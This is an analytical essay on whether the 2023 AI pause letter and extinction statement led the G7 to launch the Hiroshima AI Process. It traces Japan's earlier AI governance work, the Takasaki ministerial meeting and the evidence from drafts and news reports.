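# Did the 2023 AI risk warnings prompt the G7's Hiroshima AI Process?

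## What happened between March and May 2023, and what needs explaining?

The Hiroshima AI Process is a series of talks among the members of the Group of Seven (G7) on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request. The G7's leaders ordered the talks on 20 May 2023, at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan, and officials held the first working-level meeting on 30 May. By the end of the year, the members had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

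Two public warnings about AI appeared in spring 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems (the "pause letter"). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the "extinction statement"). The G7's Hiroshima summit took place between the two. The dates alone don't establish that the experts' warnings caused governments to respond.

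### How the G7 produces its texts

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. The presidency rotates among the members every year, and the country that holds it hosts the meetings, proposes the agenda and writes the drafts that the others then negotiate. Japan held the presidency in 2023, so its officials had unusual influence over what the G7 discussed that year, although the other members still had to agree to the text.

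Much of the work of a G7 summit happens beforehand, in meetings of ministers. The digital and technology ministers met on 29 and 30 April 2023 in Takasaki, a city north-west of Tokyo. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which ran the G7's AI talks that year, hosted them together with the Digital Agency and the economy ministry. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) describes the event as one of the ministerial meetings of the Hiroshima summit, so it was part of the preparation for Hiroshima from the start.

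The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023), a set of slides dated 28 June, shows how the ministers' work reached the leaders. In Takasaki the ministers adopted an action plan on interoperability, which means making different countries' AI rules and tools work together without making them identical. They also agreed to set up a forum for the G7 to discuss generative AI. Three weeks later the leaders welcomed the action plan in their communiqué, the summit's negotiated statement, and ordered the creation of the Hiroshima AI Process.

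AI was a fairly small part of both meetings. It was one of six themes in Takasaki, alongside others such as cross-border data flows and digital competition. In the leaders' communiqué, digital policy is the sixteenth of 21 sections.

The leaders told their ministers to work with two other bodies that recur in these texts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its members adopted non-binding AI Principles in May 2019. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body launched in June 2020 with G7 support.

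### What the two warnings asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 on 14 March. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance.

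The letter also contained a longer list of proposals, meant for developers and policymakers together. These included regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help tell synthetic content from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The letter does not mention the G7, but a footnote cites the OECD AI Principles as a precedent for requiring that AI systems be safe.

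The letter raised concerns about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation, for which it is often remembered. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), published in the institute's newsletter two days after the letter, listed bias, disinformation and intellectual-property theft among the harms that called for better governance. The letter could therefore have influenced a G7 text about disinformation and copyright, even if that text did not mention extinction.

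The first signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, also reported the first objections. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, called the moratorium a terrible idea. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the letter added to the hype, and pointed out that she and her colleagues had written a paper in late 2020 on the dangers of ever larger language models. Concern about these systems therefore predated the letter, and some of it came from people who did not support a pause.

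The extinction statement proposes no specific measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text, which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that the omission was deliberate (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He feared that listing 30 interventions would dilute the message, and he wanted a sentence that experts could sign even if they disagreed about remedies.

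More than 350 people had signed the May statement by the day of its release, including the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. By contrast, few people at the leading labs had signed the March letter. Bengio signed both documents. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the May statement, having left Google earlier that month to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

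Experts also raised the alarm that spring outside the two documents, as Hinton's departure shows. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden in May. Altman then told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, four days before the leaders' communiqué, that the risks justified government intervention. Here, "the warnings" means only the letter and the statement, so evidence that a leader was worried about AI in May would not by itself show that the letter was the reason.

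### When the letter became public

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the public doesn't seem to have seen it until a week later. The earliest reports are dated 29 March. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) appeared on *Time*'s website at 04:01 UTC that day, one minute past midnight in New York and early afternoon in Tokyo. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a discussion forum post timestamped 04:04, linked to the text. The next morning Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote in *Fortune* that the letter had come out "yesterday".

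The round hour looks like the end of a press embargo, and one commenter on the forum said that there was an embargo and somebody had broken it. More than 1,000 names were already on the list, so many people had seen the letter before 29 March, and an official could in principle have been one of them. For the G7 as a whole, though, 29 March is the safer starting point. Many chronologies use 22 March, probably because that date is printed on the letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) more carefully described the letter as "dated March 22".

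The table counts days from both dates.

| Date | Event | Days from the letter's printed date | Days from its publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | about four months before | about four months before |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 8 before | 15 before |
| 22 March 2023 | Date printed on the pause letter | 0 | 7 before |
| 29 March 2023 | First press coverage of the pause letter | 7 | 0 |
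| 30 April 2023 | G7 digital and technology ministers adopt their declaration in Takasaki | 39 | 32 |
| 20 May 2023 | G7 leaders' communiqué in Hiroshima orders the Hiroshima AI Process | 59 | 52 |
| 30 May 2023 | First working-group meeting; extinction statement | 69 | 62 |

Going by its printed date, the letter came 39 days before the Takasaki declaration and 59 days before the communiqué. Counting from its publication shortens both gaps by a week. The extinction statement came ten days after the communiqué.

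Even the shorter figures slightly overstate how long the letter had to influence a text. They run to the day ministers or leaders adopted it, but officials negotiate the draft before then. If the passage on generative AI was already in the draft by early April, the letter had only days to influence it, and if the passage was there before 29 March, the letter cannot have prompted it.

### The two launch dates

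Accounts of the Hiroshima AI Process differ on when it began, because two events have a fair claim to be the launch.

One event to explain is the leaders' order to set up the process. The Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), a Japanese government compilation of the summit's digital texts, shows that the leaders discussed AI on 19 May, during a working lunch that began at about 13:45 and lasted some 80 minutes. The lunch also covered the world economy and trade. The name "Hiroshima AI Process" appears in the summary of that lunch. In the communiqué, dated 20 May, the leaders formally "task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" through a G7 working group.

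The other date is 30 May, when the work started. In its June slides, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote that it had launched the process and held the first working-group meeting that day. Both dates are correct, but somebody who takes 30 May as the launch will find that the extinction statement came out the same day, and may suspect a connection.

It is uncertain whether the meeting or the statement came first that day. The ministry gives no time for the meeting, and the Center for AI Safety put no hour on its press release. The Australian broadcaster ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global* reports that the statement came out "overnight". Tokyo is an hour behind Sydney at that time of year, so the release would have come in the Japanese evening or night, after any meeting held in office hours there. However, a call scheduled to suit G7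 officials in Europe and North America could easily have run into the Tokyo evening.

The G7 officials' first meeting on AI regulation was scheduled before the extinction statement came out. Reuters' *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week* (2023) reported that Japan's communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, announced it on Friday 26 May. He said the subjects would include intellectual property, disinformation and how to govern the technology. The statement therefore prompted neither the order nor the meeting, unless officials had seen it in advance. Roose describes it passing from a few well-known scientists to employees of the labs, and doesn't mention governments.

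The deadline in the leaders' order is also ambiguous. In English, the leaders asked for the process to be established "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", which could set a deadline for either establishing the process or holding the discussions. The government's provisional Japanese translation applies it to establishing the process. But according to the Japanese summary of the lunch on 19 May, ministers were to start talking promptly and report their results within the year. Matsumoto also understood the deadline to be for results, telling reporters that he hoped to have suggestions for the leaders by year-end, and the work followed that schedule. The deadline that needs explaining is therefore the one for results.

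### Three explanations

One explanation is that the warnings prompted the G7 to act. The pause letter had famous signatories and drew worldwide coverage within hours, and on this account it made heads of government feel they had to address generative AI. Of the two warnings, only the letter could have prompted the order of 20 May, because the extinction statement came later. The explanation also requires a route from the letter to the G7, such as a minister who raised it with colleagues or a passage added to a draft after 29 March.

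Another explanation is that Japan and the OECD had been working on AI governance for years, so a Japanese presidency would have brought the subject to the G7 in 2023 whatever anybody published in March. The letter's footnote on the OECD AI Principles supports this slightly, because the institute was citing an international standard that G7 members had already adopted. However, long-standing plans explain the sudden haste poorly. They would explain why AI was on the agenda, but not necessarily why the G7 created a new process on one kind of AI with results due in seven months.

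The last candidate is ChatGPT. It had more than 100 million users by early February 2023, and regulators in several countries were soon trying to decide how to respond. If ChatGPT prompted the G7 to act, it is a common cause of the letter and the leaders' order, and the letter only seems to have produced the order. The letter itself offers decent evidence for half of this, that it was a reaction to the new systems. It criticized a race among labs in "recent months" and called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then two weeks old.

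Reuters' report of 26 May presented the G7 meeting as a response to tools like ChatGPT and mentioned the European Union's coming AI law, but not the pause letter. This is weak evidence against the letter's influence, because a short wire story leaves a lot out and the background a reporter chose may not be what officials had in mind.

These explanations can all be true. ChatGPT might have made some G7 response likely while the letter made it quicker, and the OECD's earlier work could have supplied the text in either case. The question is how much each contributed, and to which aspects of the response.

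### Four things to explain

The question of whether the warnings prompted the Hiroshima AI Process covers four separate outcomes, and the answer may not be the same for all of them.

The broadest outcome to explain is that AI governance was on the G7's agenda in 2023. The letter had the least time to influence this outcome, because a presidency plans its ministerial meetings well in advance and "responsible AI and AI governance" was a theme of the whole Takasaki meeting.

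The G7's focus on generative AI also needs explaining. The members could have discussed only interoperability and technical standards, which take up a good part of the communiqué's AI passage. Something that had recently become pressing made them single out generative AI, and both the letter and ChatGPT fit that description.

The leaders' order needs its own explanation. The ministers had already agreed in Takasaki to create a forum on generative AI, and they could have set it up on their own authority. Instead, the leaders took it up themselves, named it after the host city, and wanted results within the year. Public alarm might explain why they stepped in, but so might a host government's usual wish for a summit achievement with its name on it.

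The fourth outcome to explain is the content of what the G7 later agreed. 江間 (2025), *HAIP報告枠組みの全体概要と参加企業へのインタビュー結果報告*, a set of slides by the University of Tokyo researcher Arisa Ema, lists a leaders' statement in October 2023, with guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, and a wider policy framework in December. This is the only one of the four outcomes that the extinction statement could have affected. The statement came out on the day the working group first met, which left five months for it to influence the code.

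## What AI work did Japan, the G7 and the OECD already have under way?

Japan had raised AI at the G7 during its previous presidency, in 2016. That April, its communications minister proposed guidelines for AI research and development to the other G7 ministers at a meeting in Takamatsu. If long-standing plans explain why AI was on the agenda in 2023, they began with this proposal.

The G7 ministers who met in Takasaki gave the same account in their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023): "In 2016, we initiated an international discussion on AI principles." They wrote that this discussion helped pave the way for the OECD AI Principles of 2019 and for the OECD's AI observatory and network of experts. The last step they listed was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020.

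A declaration is weak evidence about its own origins. Diplomats like to cite precedents, and the presidency writes the drafts, so a declaration from Japan's presidency would naturally start with a Japanese initiative. In seven years of earlier work, one could probably find a precedent for almost any item on a 2023 agenda. The case for earlier planning needs stronger evidence, such as officials who kept working on AI, or work that was due to produce a result in 2023.

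### From Takamatsu to the OECD AI Principles

The 2016 proposal required little of the other ministers. In *Greetings from Hosting Government*, Nishigata captioned his photographs from Takamatsu "Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline", which describes an offer to discuss writing a guideline, not an agreement on one.

The follow-up happened mostly in Tokyo. According to 上河辺's report for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) set up an expert council on AI in October 2016 and ran it until 2022. In July 2017 the council published draft guidelines for AI development, which were, according to their title, for international discussion. In August 2019 it added guidelines on the use of AI, meant for service providers and business users. Companies did not have to follow either set. By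 the time MIC ran the G7's AI talks in 2023, it had spent about six years on the subject. MIC's own timeline of AI rule-making, which it used in a later slide presentation, starts with the council.

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the ministries, worked on a parallel text. It convened a panel in 2018, and in March 2019 the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI as common principles for all its ministries. Japan then put them to the G20, the larger group of major economies, which it chaired that year. The document sets out three basic values (human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and seven principles, which cover education and innovation as well as privacy and security. Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained in CSIS's *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation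 and Its Impact on the 2023 G7* that the government wanted to use AI to achieve these values rather than restrict AI to protect them.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) turned the principles into guidance for companies in July 2021 and revised it in January 2022. Like the principles, the guidance was voluntary. Habuka cites a July 2021 METI report which concluded that binding rules for AI across all sectors were unnecessary for the time being. So when Japan took over the G7 presidency, it already favored soft law, meaning non-binding guidelines and standards.

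The OECD's members adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019, about eight weeks after Japan's government had settled on its own set. The OECD describes its principles as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They consist of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments on national policy and international cooperation. In June the G20's trade and digital ministers, meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, agreed on AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Both sets are non-binding, but every G7 country belongs to both groups, so by the middle of 2019 they had all endorsed much the same principles twice.

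Nishigata's career is the best evidence that the talk in Takamatsu led to the OECD text. He was an MIC official who moved to the OECD in 2017 and worked there until 2021, scoping and drafting the AI Principles and working on the observatory. He then returned to MIC and also became a vice-chair of the OECD's working party on AI governance. His career shows that people as well as ideas were moving between the ministry and the OECD. It doesn't show that Japan wrote the principles, since the OECD has dozens of members and they all had to agree.

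### GPAI and the Tokyo summit

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brings governments together with outside experts, mostly to carry out research projects. Its work is based on the values in the OECD AI Principles, and the OECD hosts its secretariat. By supporting its launch in 2020, the G7's members committed to taking part in a forum, but not to any rules.

Japan chaired GPAI for 2022–2023, and the partnership held its summit in Tokyo in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. A report on GPAI that METI commissioned for that fiscal year gives a commercial reason for paying attention: talks at international meetings could end up setting de facto standards that would affect Japanese companies. A government with that concern has a motive to steer the G7's discussion of AI whether or not anyone fears the technology.

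The same report describes GPAI projects on climate change and biodiversity, drug discovery, pandemics, data sharing, and social media recommendation systems, the last with Twitter's cooperation. Japan chaired GPAI in the months before its G7 presidency, but none of these projects was about generative AI, the subject that the G7 leaders would choose in May.

### The gap in 2021 and 2022

The Takasaki declaration's history of AI skips 2021 and 2022. The ministers mentioned the British presidency of 2021 and the German presidency of 2022 only in connection with other subjects. They credited Germany's presidency with work on data flows, digital infrastructure and competition in digital markets, and with a commitment to support Ukraine.

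The passages on data flows are an example of G7 work planned over several presidencies. Japan had been promoting "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely as long as governments and companies protect it. The ministers traced the idea from a G20 declaration in Osaka in 2019 to a British roadmap in 2021 and a German action plan in 2022. In Takasaki they agreed to set up a permanent arrangement to put it into practice.

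The ministers mentioned no such unfinished business on AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7群馬高崎デジタル・技術大臣会合* (2023), a section of its annual white paper, also presents the German meeting of May 2022 as a step in the G7's general work on the digital economy. Germany's ministers may well have discussed AI that year, since later ministers did not have to cite everything their predecessors did. Still, Japan inherited shared principles and a group of officials who knew the subject, but apparently no half-finished AI project with a delivery date.

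Governments were meanwhile starting to write different AI rules, which gave the G7 a new reason to discuss them. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in 2021. Members of the US Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in February 2022, and Canada proposed its own AI law that June. In December 2022 the EU and the United States released a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI and managing its risks. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, issued the first draft of an AI treaty in January 2023. Most of this happened before ChatGPT came out, and all of it before the pause letter. If the Japanese government was worried about its companies' access to foreign markets, it would have had good reason to want these rules to be compatible.

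### What Japan had announced before the letter

Japan's three host ministries announced the dates of the Takasaki meeting on 11 October 2022, about seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Digital Agency, *The schedule and name of G7 Digital Tech Ministers' Meeting*, 2022). The announcement also gives the meeting's name and venue but no agenda, so it doesn't show whether AI was already a theme.

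*G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting*, a leaflet from the Digital Agency, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, lists the full agenda. The fifth of its six items is "Responsible AI and Global AI Governance". The others cover moving data across borders, dependable networks, internet governance, new technologies, and competition in digital markets.

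The leaflet has no date. Digital Agency's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma's official website* (2023), a notice about the meeting's website, lists the same six subjects in looser wording and a different order, including the promotion of "responsible AI and AI governance". The notice is also undated, but the agency probably posted it at about the time the site opened, which was 20 February 2023 according to the first entry in the site's news log (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023). If so, AI governance was on the agenda about a month before the date printed on the pause letter and five weeks before the letter became public.

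That date is an inference. Web editors can change a notice after it goes up, and the ministries may have settled the exact wording of the six items much later. The log shows that they released messages from the three ministers on 27 March and a "Meeting Mission" on 24 April. Even so, it would be odd if the hosts had left a whole theme open until the last month. By 17 March they were already taking registrations for a preparatory conference on trusted data exchange. (The conference took place on 29 March, the day the letter became public, which is a good reminder that two events can share a date by accident.)

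The February date is strong evidence that the letter did not put AI governance on the agenda, but much weaker evidence against ChatGPT, which had been out for nearly three months by then. Two details suggest that the theme didn't depend on ChatGPT either. Its wording uses the vocabulary of the 2019 principles and doesn't mention chatbots or generated content. And in the leaflet, the hosts justified the meeting by the pandemic, Russia's aggression against Ukraine, authoritarian countries and cooperation with the "Global South", a loose term for developing and emerging countries. They did not cite any recent advance in AI as a reason. However, no announcement from before ChatGPT's release lists AI among the themes, so ChatGPT could still have moved it up from a sub-item to a heading of its own.

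### A forecast of the meeting

Habuka's paper for CSIS is useful because he was trying to predict what the ministers would do. He refers to December 2022 as past and 1 April 2023 as still to come, so he finished the text between those dates. He could have seen the pause letter only if he finished in the last few days of that period. He mentions neither the letter nor ChatGPT in his account of Japan's policy and the coming G7 talks.

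He expected the digital ministers to discuss a "human-centric approach to AI", and he thought the main difficulty would be the split among the members. France, Germany and Italy would come under the EU's AI Act, and Canada was planning a broad law of its own. Japan, the United Kingdom and, for the moment, the United States preferred non-binding guidance and rules for particular sectors, though Congress could change the US position. The G7 would therefore have to work out how countries with different approaches could work together.

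Habuka suggested three possible steps, from easiest to hardest. Countries could first share reports of AI incidents and examples of good practice. They could then turn the examples that applied more generally into international standards. The last step was interoperability, meaning that a certificate or impact assessment a company obtained under one country's rules would also count in another. He thought it premature to discuss the details of interoperability because members had not yet adopted their AI laws.

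His forecast of the planned part of the meeting was good. The ministers put interoperability in the title of their action plan sooner than he expected, but the plan consisted mostly of the steps he had considered easier. He did not foresee the paragraph on generative AI. He was one outside expert and did not have to cover everything, but he was writing about this meeting after ChatGPT's release, and he evidently thought he could describe its AI agenda without mentioning generative AI.

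### The interoperability action plan

The G7 (2023) published the five-point plan as Annex 5 to the Takasaki declaration. In the first point, the ministers supported "interoperable tools for trustworthy AI". Under the declaration, such tools include regulation, technical standards and assurance techniques, which are ways of checking that a system does what its makers claim.

Under the second point, the ministers promised to raise awareness of the work of organisations that write international technical standards, help people take part in it, and encourage adoption of the standards. Under the third, they would try to promote dialogue through a workshop or round table on risk management, auditing and possible certification schemes. Under the fourth, they welcomed work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) on ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy.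 Finally, they wanted to help developing and emerging economies apply the OECD AI Principles.

The plan is not very demanding. Its only event is the workshop, which has no date. The ministers did not agree to interoperability in Habuka's strong sense, which would mean recognising one another's certificates. It was also somewhat unclear what was supposed to interoperate. The published English title refers to "tools for trustworthy AI", while a Cabinet Office slide gives the broader "AI governance frameworks".

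Generative AI appears once in the plan, at the end of the fourth point, where the ministers said they would cooperate on future opportunities and challenges with AI, "including generative AI". The plan would still make sense without those three words, as one would expect if officials had designed it for AI in general and then added a reference to a current topic. But a committee writing from scratch in April could also have produced such a plan.

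Other evidence makes the earlier origin more likely. In the declaration, the ministers commended the OECD's "work to date" on mapping what different frameworks for trustworthy AI have in common and where they differ. The OECD had therefore already begun the comparison that an interoperability plan would need, although it is unclear from the phrase when that work began. Nishigata later wrote that interoperability had been the focus of the G7 working group's discussions on AI. The plan also addresses the problem Habuka had described, that members have different kinds of law.

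There is no public trace of the plan itself from before the letter, though. The earliest press report, The Yomiuri Shimbun's *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023), is dated 20 April, three weeks after the letter was published, and drew on a draft of the ministers' statement. The report presented the plan as a way to create a safe environment for technology such as ChatGPT, but the text that the ministers adopted ten days later is mainly about standards.

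### What the early record lacks

No plan from before 22 March for a separate G7 process on generative AI has been found. The October announcement has no agenda, the website notice lists AI governance without specifying any kind of AI, and Habuka's forecast does not mention such a process. None of the three mentions leaders ordering new talks with results due by the end of the year.

This absence is suggestive, but notices and leaflets give little detail. Officials could have been discussing generative AI in working papers that winter while the public agenda stayed general. Such a plan could also have started at the OECD, particularly in any work it was doing on language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. An OECD paper on these models from before March 2023 would weaken the case that the letter prompted the Hiroshima process, but it would fully count as earlier planning only if the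 work had begun before ChatGPT came out.

上河辺 reports that the working group for the Hiroshima AI Process consisted of the national representatives who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting. So when the leaders asked for a new process on 20 May, the G7 already had a team that had spent months negotiating about AI. This helps explain how the talks could begin ten days later.

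## When and how did generative AI get onto the G7 agenda?

The earliest known document connecting ChatGPT with Japan's G7 summit came from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), not from a ministry. The party set up a project team on AI on 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, ChatGPT had made the party fear that the government was acting too slowly. DIGITIMES cited the view of the *Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun*, a Japanese business daily, that leadership on AI strategy was passing from the ministries to the politicians.

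### What the ruling party proposed

The team held seven hearings, the last on 23 March. Its witnesses were mostly officials, professors and people from AI companies, and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary spoke about ChatGPT on 17 March. The team's draft white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023) by 自民党 (the party's Japanese name), is dated 30 March. Hiroyuki Sanbe, one of the lawyers in the working group that helped write it, announced its publication the same day in *AI White Paper* (2023).

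The pause letter became public in the early afternoon of 29 March, Tokyo time, so the drafters had about a day to react to it. Their draft mentions neither the letter nor the idea of halting AI development. It is 19 pages long and makes detailed recommendations on computing power, data, schools and the civil service, so the team must have done nearly all the work before the letter appeared.

The team began the draft with ChatGPT, writing that it had shocked the world because people who had never written code could suddenly use advanced AI at little or no cost. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, had told the team in February that the technology would probably affect almost all white-collar work. The team's list of risks included plausible falsehoods, convincing fake images and voices, invasion of privacy, cyberattacks and military use, but not human extinction or the loss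 of control over AI.

The team recommended that Japan use the G7 summit and other international meetings to take an active part in writing AI rules. Its reasons were largely commercial, though it also cited national security. AI products were crossing borders, and the leading models came mainly from American and European companies. The EU and the United States had been working on AI laws since about 2019, while Japan relied on voluntary guidance. The team feared that Japan's AI market would become isolated if its rules differed too much from those elsewhere.

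This recommendation is a single sentence about AI in general, and the team did not propose a new G7 process or a deadline. The team may also have got the idea from officials. The Digital Agency, one of the hosts of the Takasaki meeting, briefed the team at the first hearing, and AI governance was probably on the Takasaki agenda by late February. Even so, the draft is good evidence that Japanese politicians thinking about ChatGPT could see the summit as a place to discuss AI rules without prompting from the pause letter.

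It is also evidence that the focus on generative AI did not come from earlier planning. The team wrote that AI was spreading at an unforeseen speed, which was changing the assumptions behind Japan's existing policy, and that the government had no plans for a new AI strategy in 2023. If the government had long been preparing a generative AI initiative, it would presumably have told its own party.

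### Italy's ban and Altman's visit

ChatGPT became a matter of dispute within the G7 at the end of March, when Italy took it offline to investigate whether it broke the rules on personal data. Other European countries began to consider similar measures. The ban came within days of the pause letter, but Italy's stated concern was how a product already in use handled personal data, while the letter asked labs to stop training more powerful systems.

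Arab News' *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023), a Reuters story from 10 April, contains the earliest known public remark by a Japanese minister that ties ChatGPT to a G7 meeting. Taro Kono, the digital minister, wanted his G7 colleagues to discuss AI technologies including ChatGPT in Takasaki and issue a "united message of G7". He was also considering whether Japanese civil servants could use ChatGPT, and hoped AI would lighten their work, but he thought ChatGPT would be hard to introduce soon because of problems such as the falsehoods it produced.

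Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida the same day, on his first foreign trip since ChatGPT's launch. Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno told reporters that they had discussed the technology's progress and merits, and risks including privacy and copyright infringement. Matsuno added that the government would consider using ChatGPT if it could resolve concerns about privacy and cybersecurity.

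Seiji Kihara, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, attended the meeting. In a June newsletter to his supporters, he wrote that the government had wanted to hear directly from a developer and that Kishida had taken the lead among G7 leaders in doing so. Altman also visited the LDP's headquarters, where he said he hoped Japan would help make rules for AI, in line with what the party's team had recommended eleven days earlier.

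The reported topics don't show that the pause letter prompted the meeting, but they come only from a spokesman's summary. Altman signed the extinction statement seven weeks later, so he may well have raised larger dangers in private.

Inquirer Technology's *Japan PM Kishida Says G7 Summit Will Discuss ChatGPT* (2023) reported on 20 April that Kishida had confirmed to Kyodo, the Japanese news agency, that the leaders would discuss generative AI. He said, "International rules need to be created." The ministers had not yet met in Takasaki, so their meeting cannot have first brought generative AI to the leaders' attention. But the article gives no sign that Kishida had a new G7 process in mind.

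In the following days, a new government team took up both Japan's domestic response to ChatGPT and its preparations for the G7. The "AI Strategy Team" was made up of officials from the main ministries. The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, citing the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, gave the chatbot's spread as the reason for creating it. According to the minutes, 内閣府's *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), the team first met on 24 April for 25 minutes. The officials discussed how civil servants should handle tools such as ChatGPT and what the ministries might use them for. MIC then explained where AI would fit into the Takasaki meeting, five days away.

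The minutes show that the same group of officials, under Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the prime minister, was dealing with both ChatGPT and the G7, but they record no decision about the G7. It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that the discussion of ChatGPT affected what Japan sought in Takasaki.

### What the mid-April drafts contained

The *Yomiuri Shimbun* obtained drafts of the ministers' declaration and action plans in mid-April. The newspaper did not publish the drafts, but its descriptions of them are the closest thing to a public record of how the text changed.

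On 20 April, The Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the ministers would point out AI's serious impact on society and promote trustworthy uses of it. Members would aim for coherent governance by sharing technology and criteria for evaluating AI. They would also speed up research into AI's possible effects, ask the OECD and other organisations for analysis, and work with relevant organisations on future challenges.

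The newspaper explained the aim of coherent rules in a later article, which Asia News Network (2023) republished on 2 May. Some members were rapidly tightening their regulation of ChatGPT, and the passage was meant to balance protecting personal data and intellectual property against the risk of slowing technological development. If this is right, national reactions to ChatGPT had shaped the draft by mid-April. The newspaper did not name its sources, who may have been mostly from the Japanese side.

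Neither article reports that the mid-April drafts promised further G7 talks on generative AI. The published English articles are short, so this may be an oversight. But the 20 April article does mention an autumn meeting of competition regulators, and it presents the action plan as a response to technology such as ChatGPT. A reporter with that angle would have had good reason to mention new talks on generative AI.

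The promise therefore probably entered the text between mid-April and 30 April. This inference rests on the lack of any earlier mention of the promise, and the full draft could prove it wrong. The timing also makes it harder to rule out the pause letter, which had been public for more than two weeks by mid-April. Officials who wrote the promise in that period could have had the letter in mind, along with Italy's ban, Altman's visit and Kishida's remarks to Kyodo.

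### The negotiations in Takasaki

The ministers had six themes to discuss, but the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that talk of ChatGPT dominated the meeting. One participant told the newspaper that every minister had talked about AI, and another called the discussions "very intense". The ministers' declaration, however, deals at length with data flows, undersea cables, internet shutdowns and hardware recycling before it turns to AI. Officials had evidently prepared most of the text before the meeting.

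Events in Europe that week had made the subject more pressing. On Thursday 27 April, members of the European Parliament reached a preliminary agreement on a new draft of the AI Act, which included copyright protections aimed at generative AI. Italy lifted its ban on Friday, but the ban had already prompted other European privacy regulators to open investigations. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president, said the matter was urgent because "now everyone has AI at their fingertips."

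The members mainly disagreed over how similar their rules should be. Japan thought the G7 should avoid sweeping rules made in advance. Its industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters before the talks that Japan wanted "agile or flexible governance", according to a Reuters story in Business Recorder. The EU, by contrast, was about to pass a detailed law.

The Europeans nevertheless resisted consistent rules. Asia News Network reported that they apparently feared Japan and the United States, which were wary of regulation, would hold them back. Rules that all the members could accept might well be weaker than the AI Act, and companies could then cite a G7 commitment to consistency against the stricter European law. A phrase about assessing AI models under common standards disappeared from the declaration. The EU also wanted to describe talks between governments on AI rules as a "long-term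 goal".

At Japan's initiative, the members settled on "interoperability", which let each keep its own kind of law. The ministers accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". They agreed that regulation should be based on risk, as in the EU's draft law, while leaving an open environment for AI development, as Japan wished.

This account doesn't fully fit the evidence from Nishigata and Habuka that interoperability was part of the plan well before April. Perhaps officials had been preparing a plan on interoperability all along, and Japan tried for something stronger in the declaration before falling back on it. Or the word may have become prominent only when the stronger language failed. The two *Yomiuri* articles don't settle the matter.

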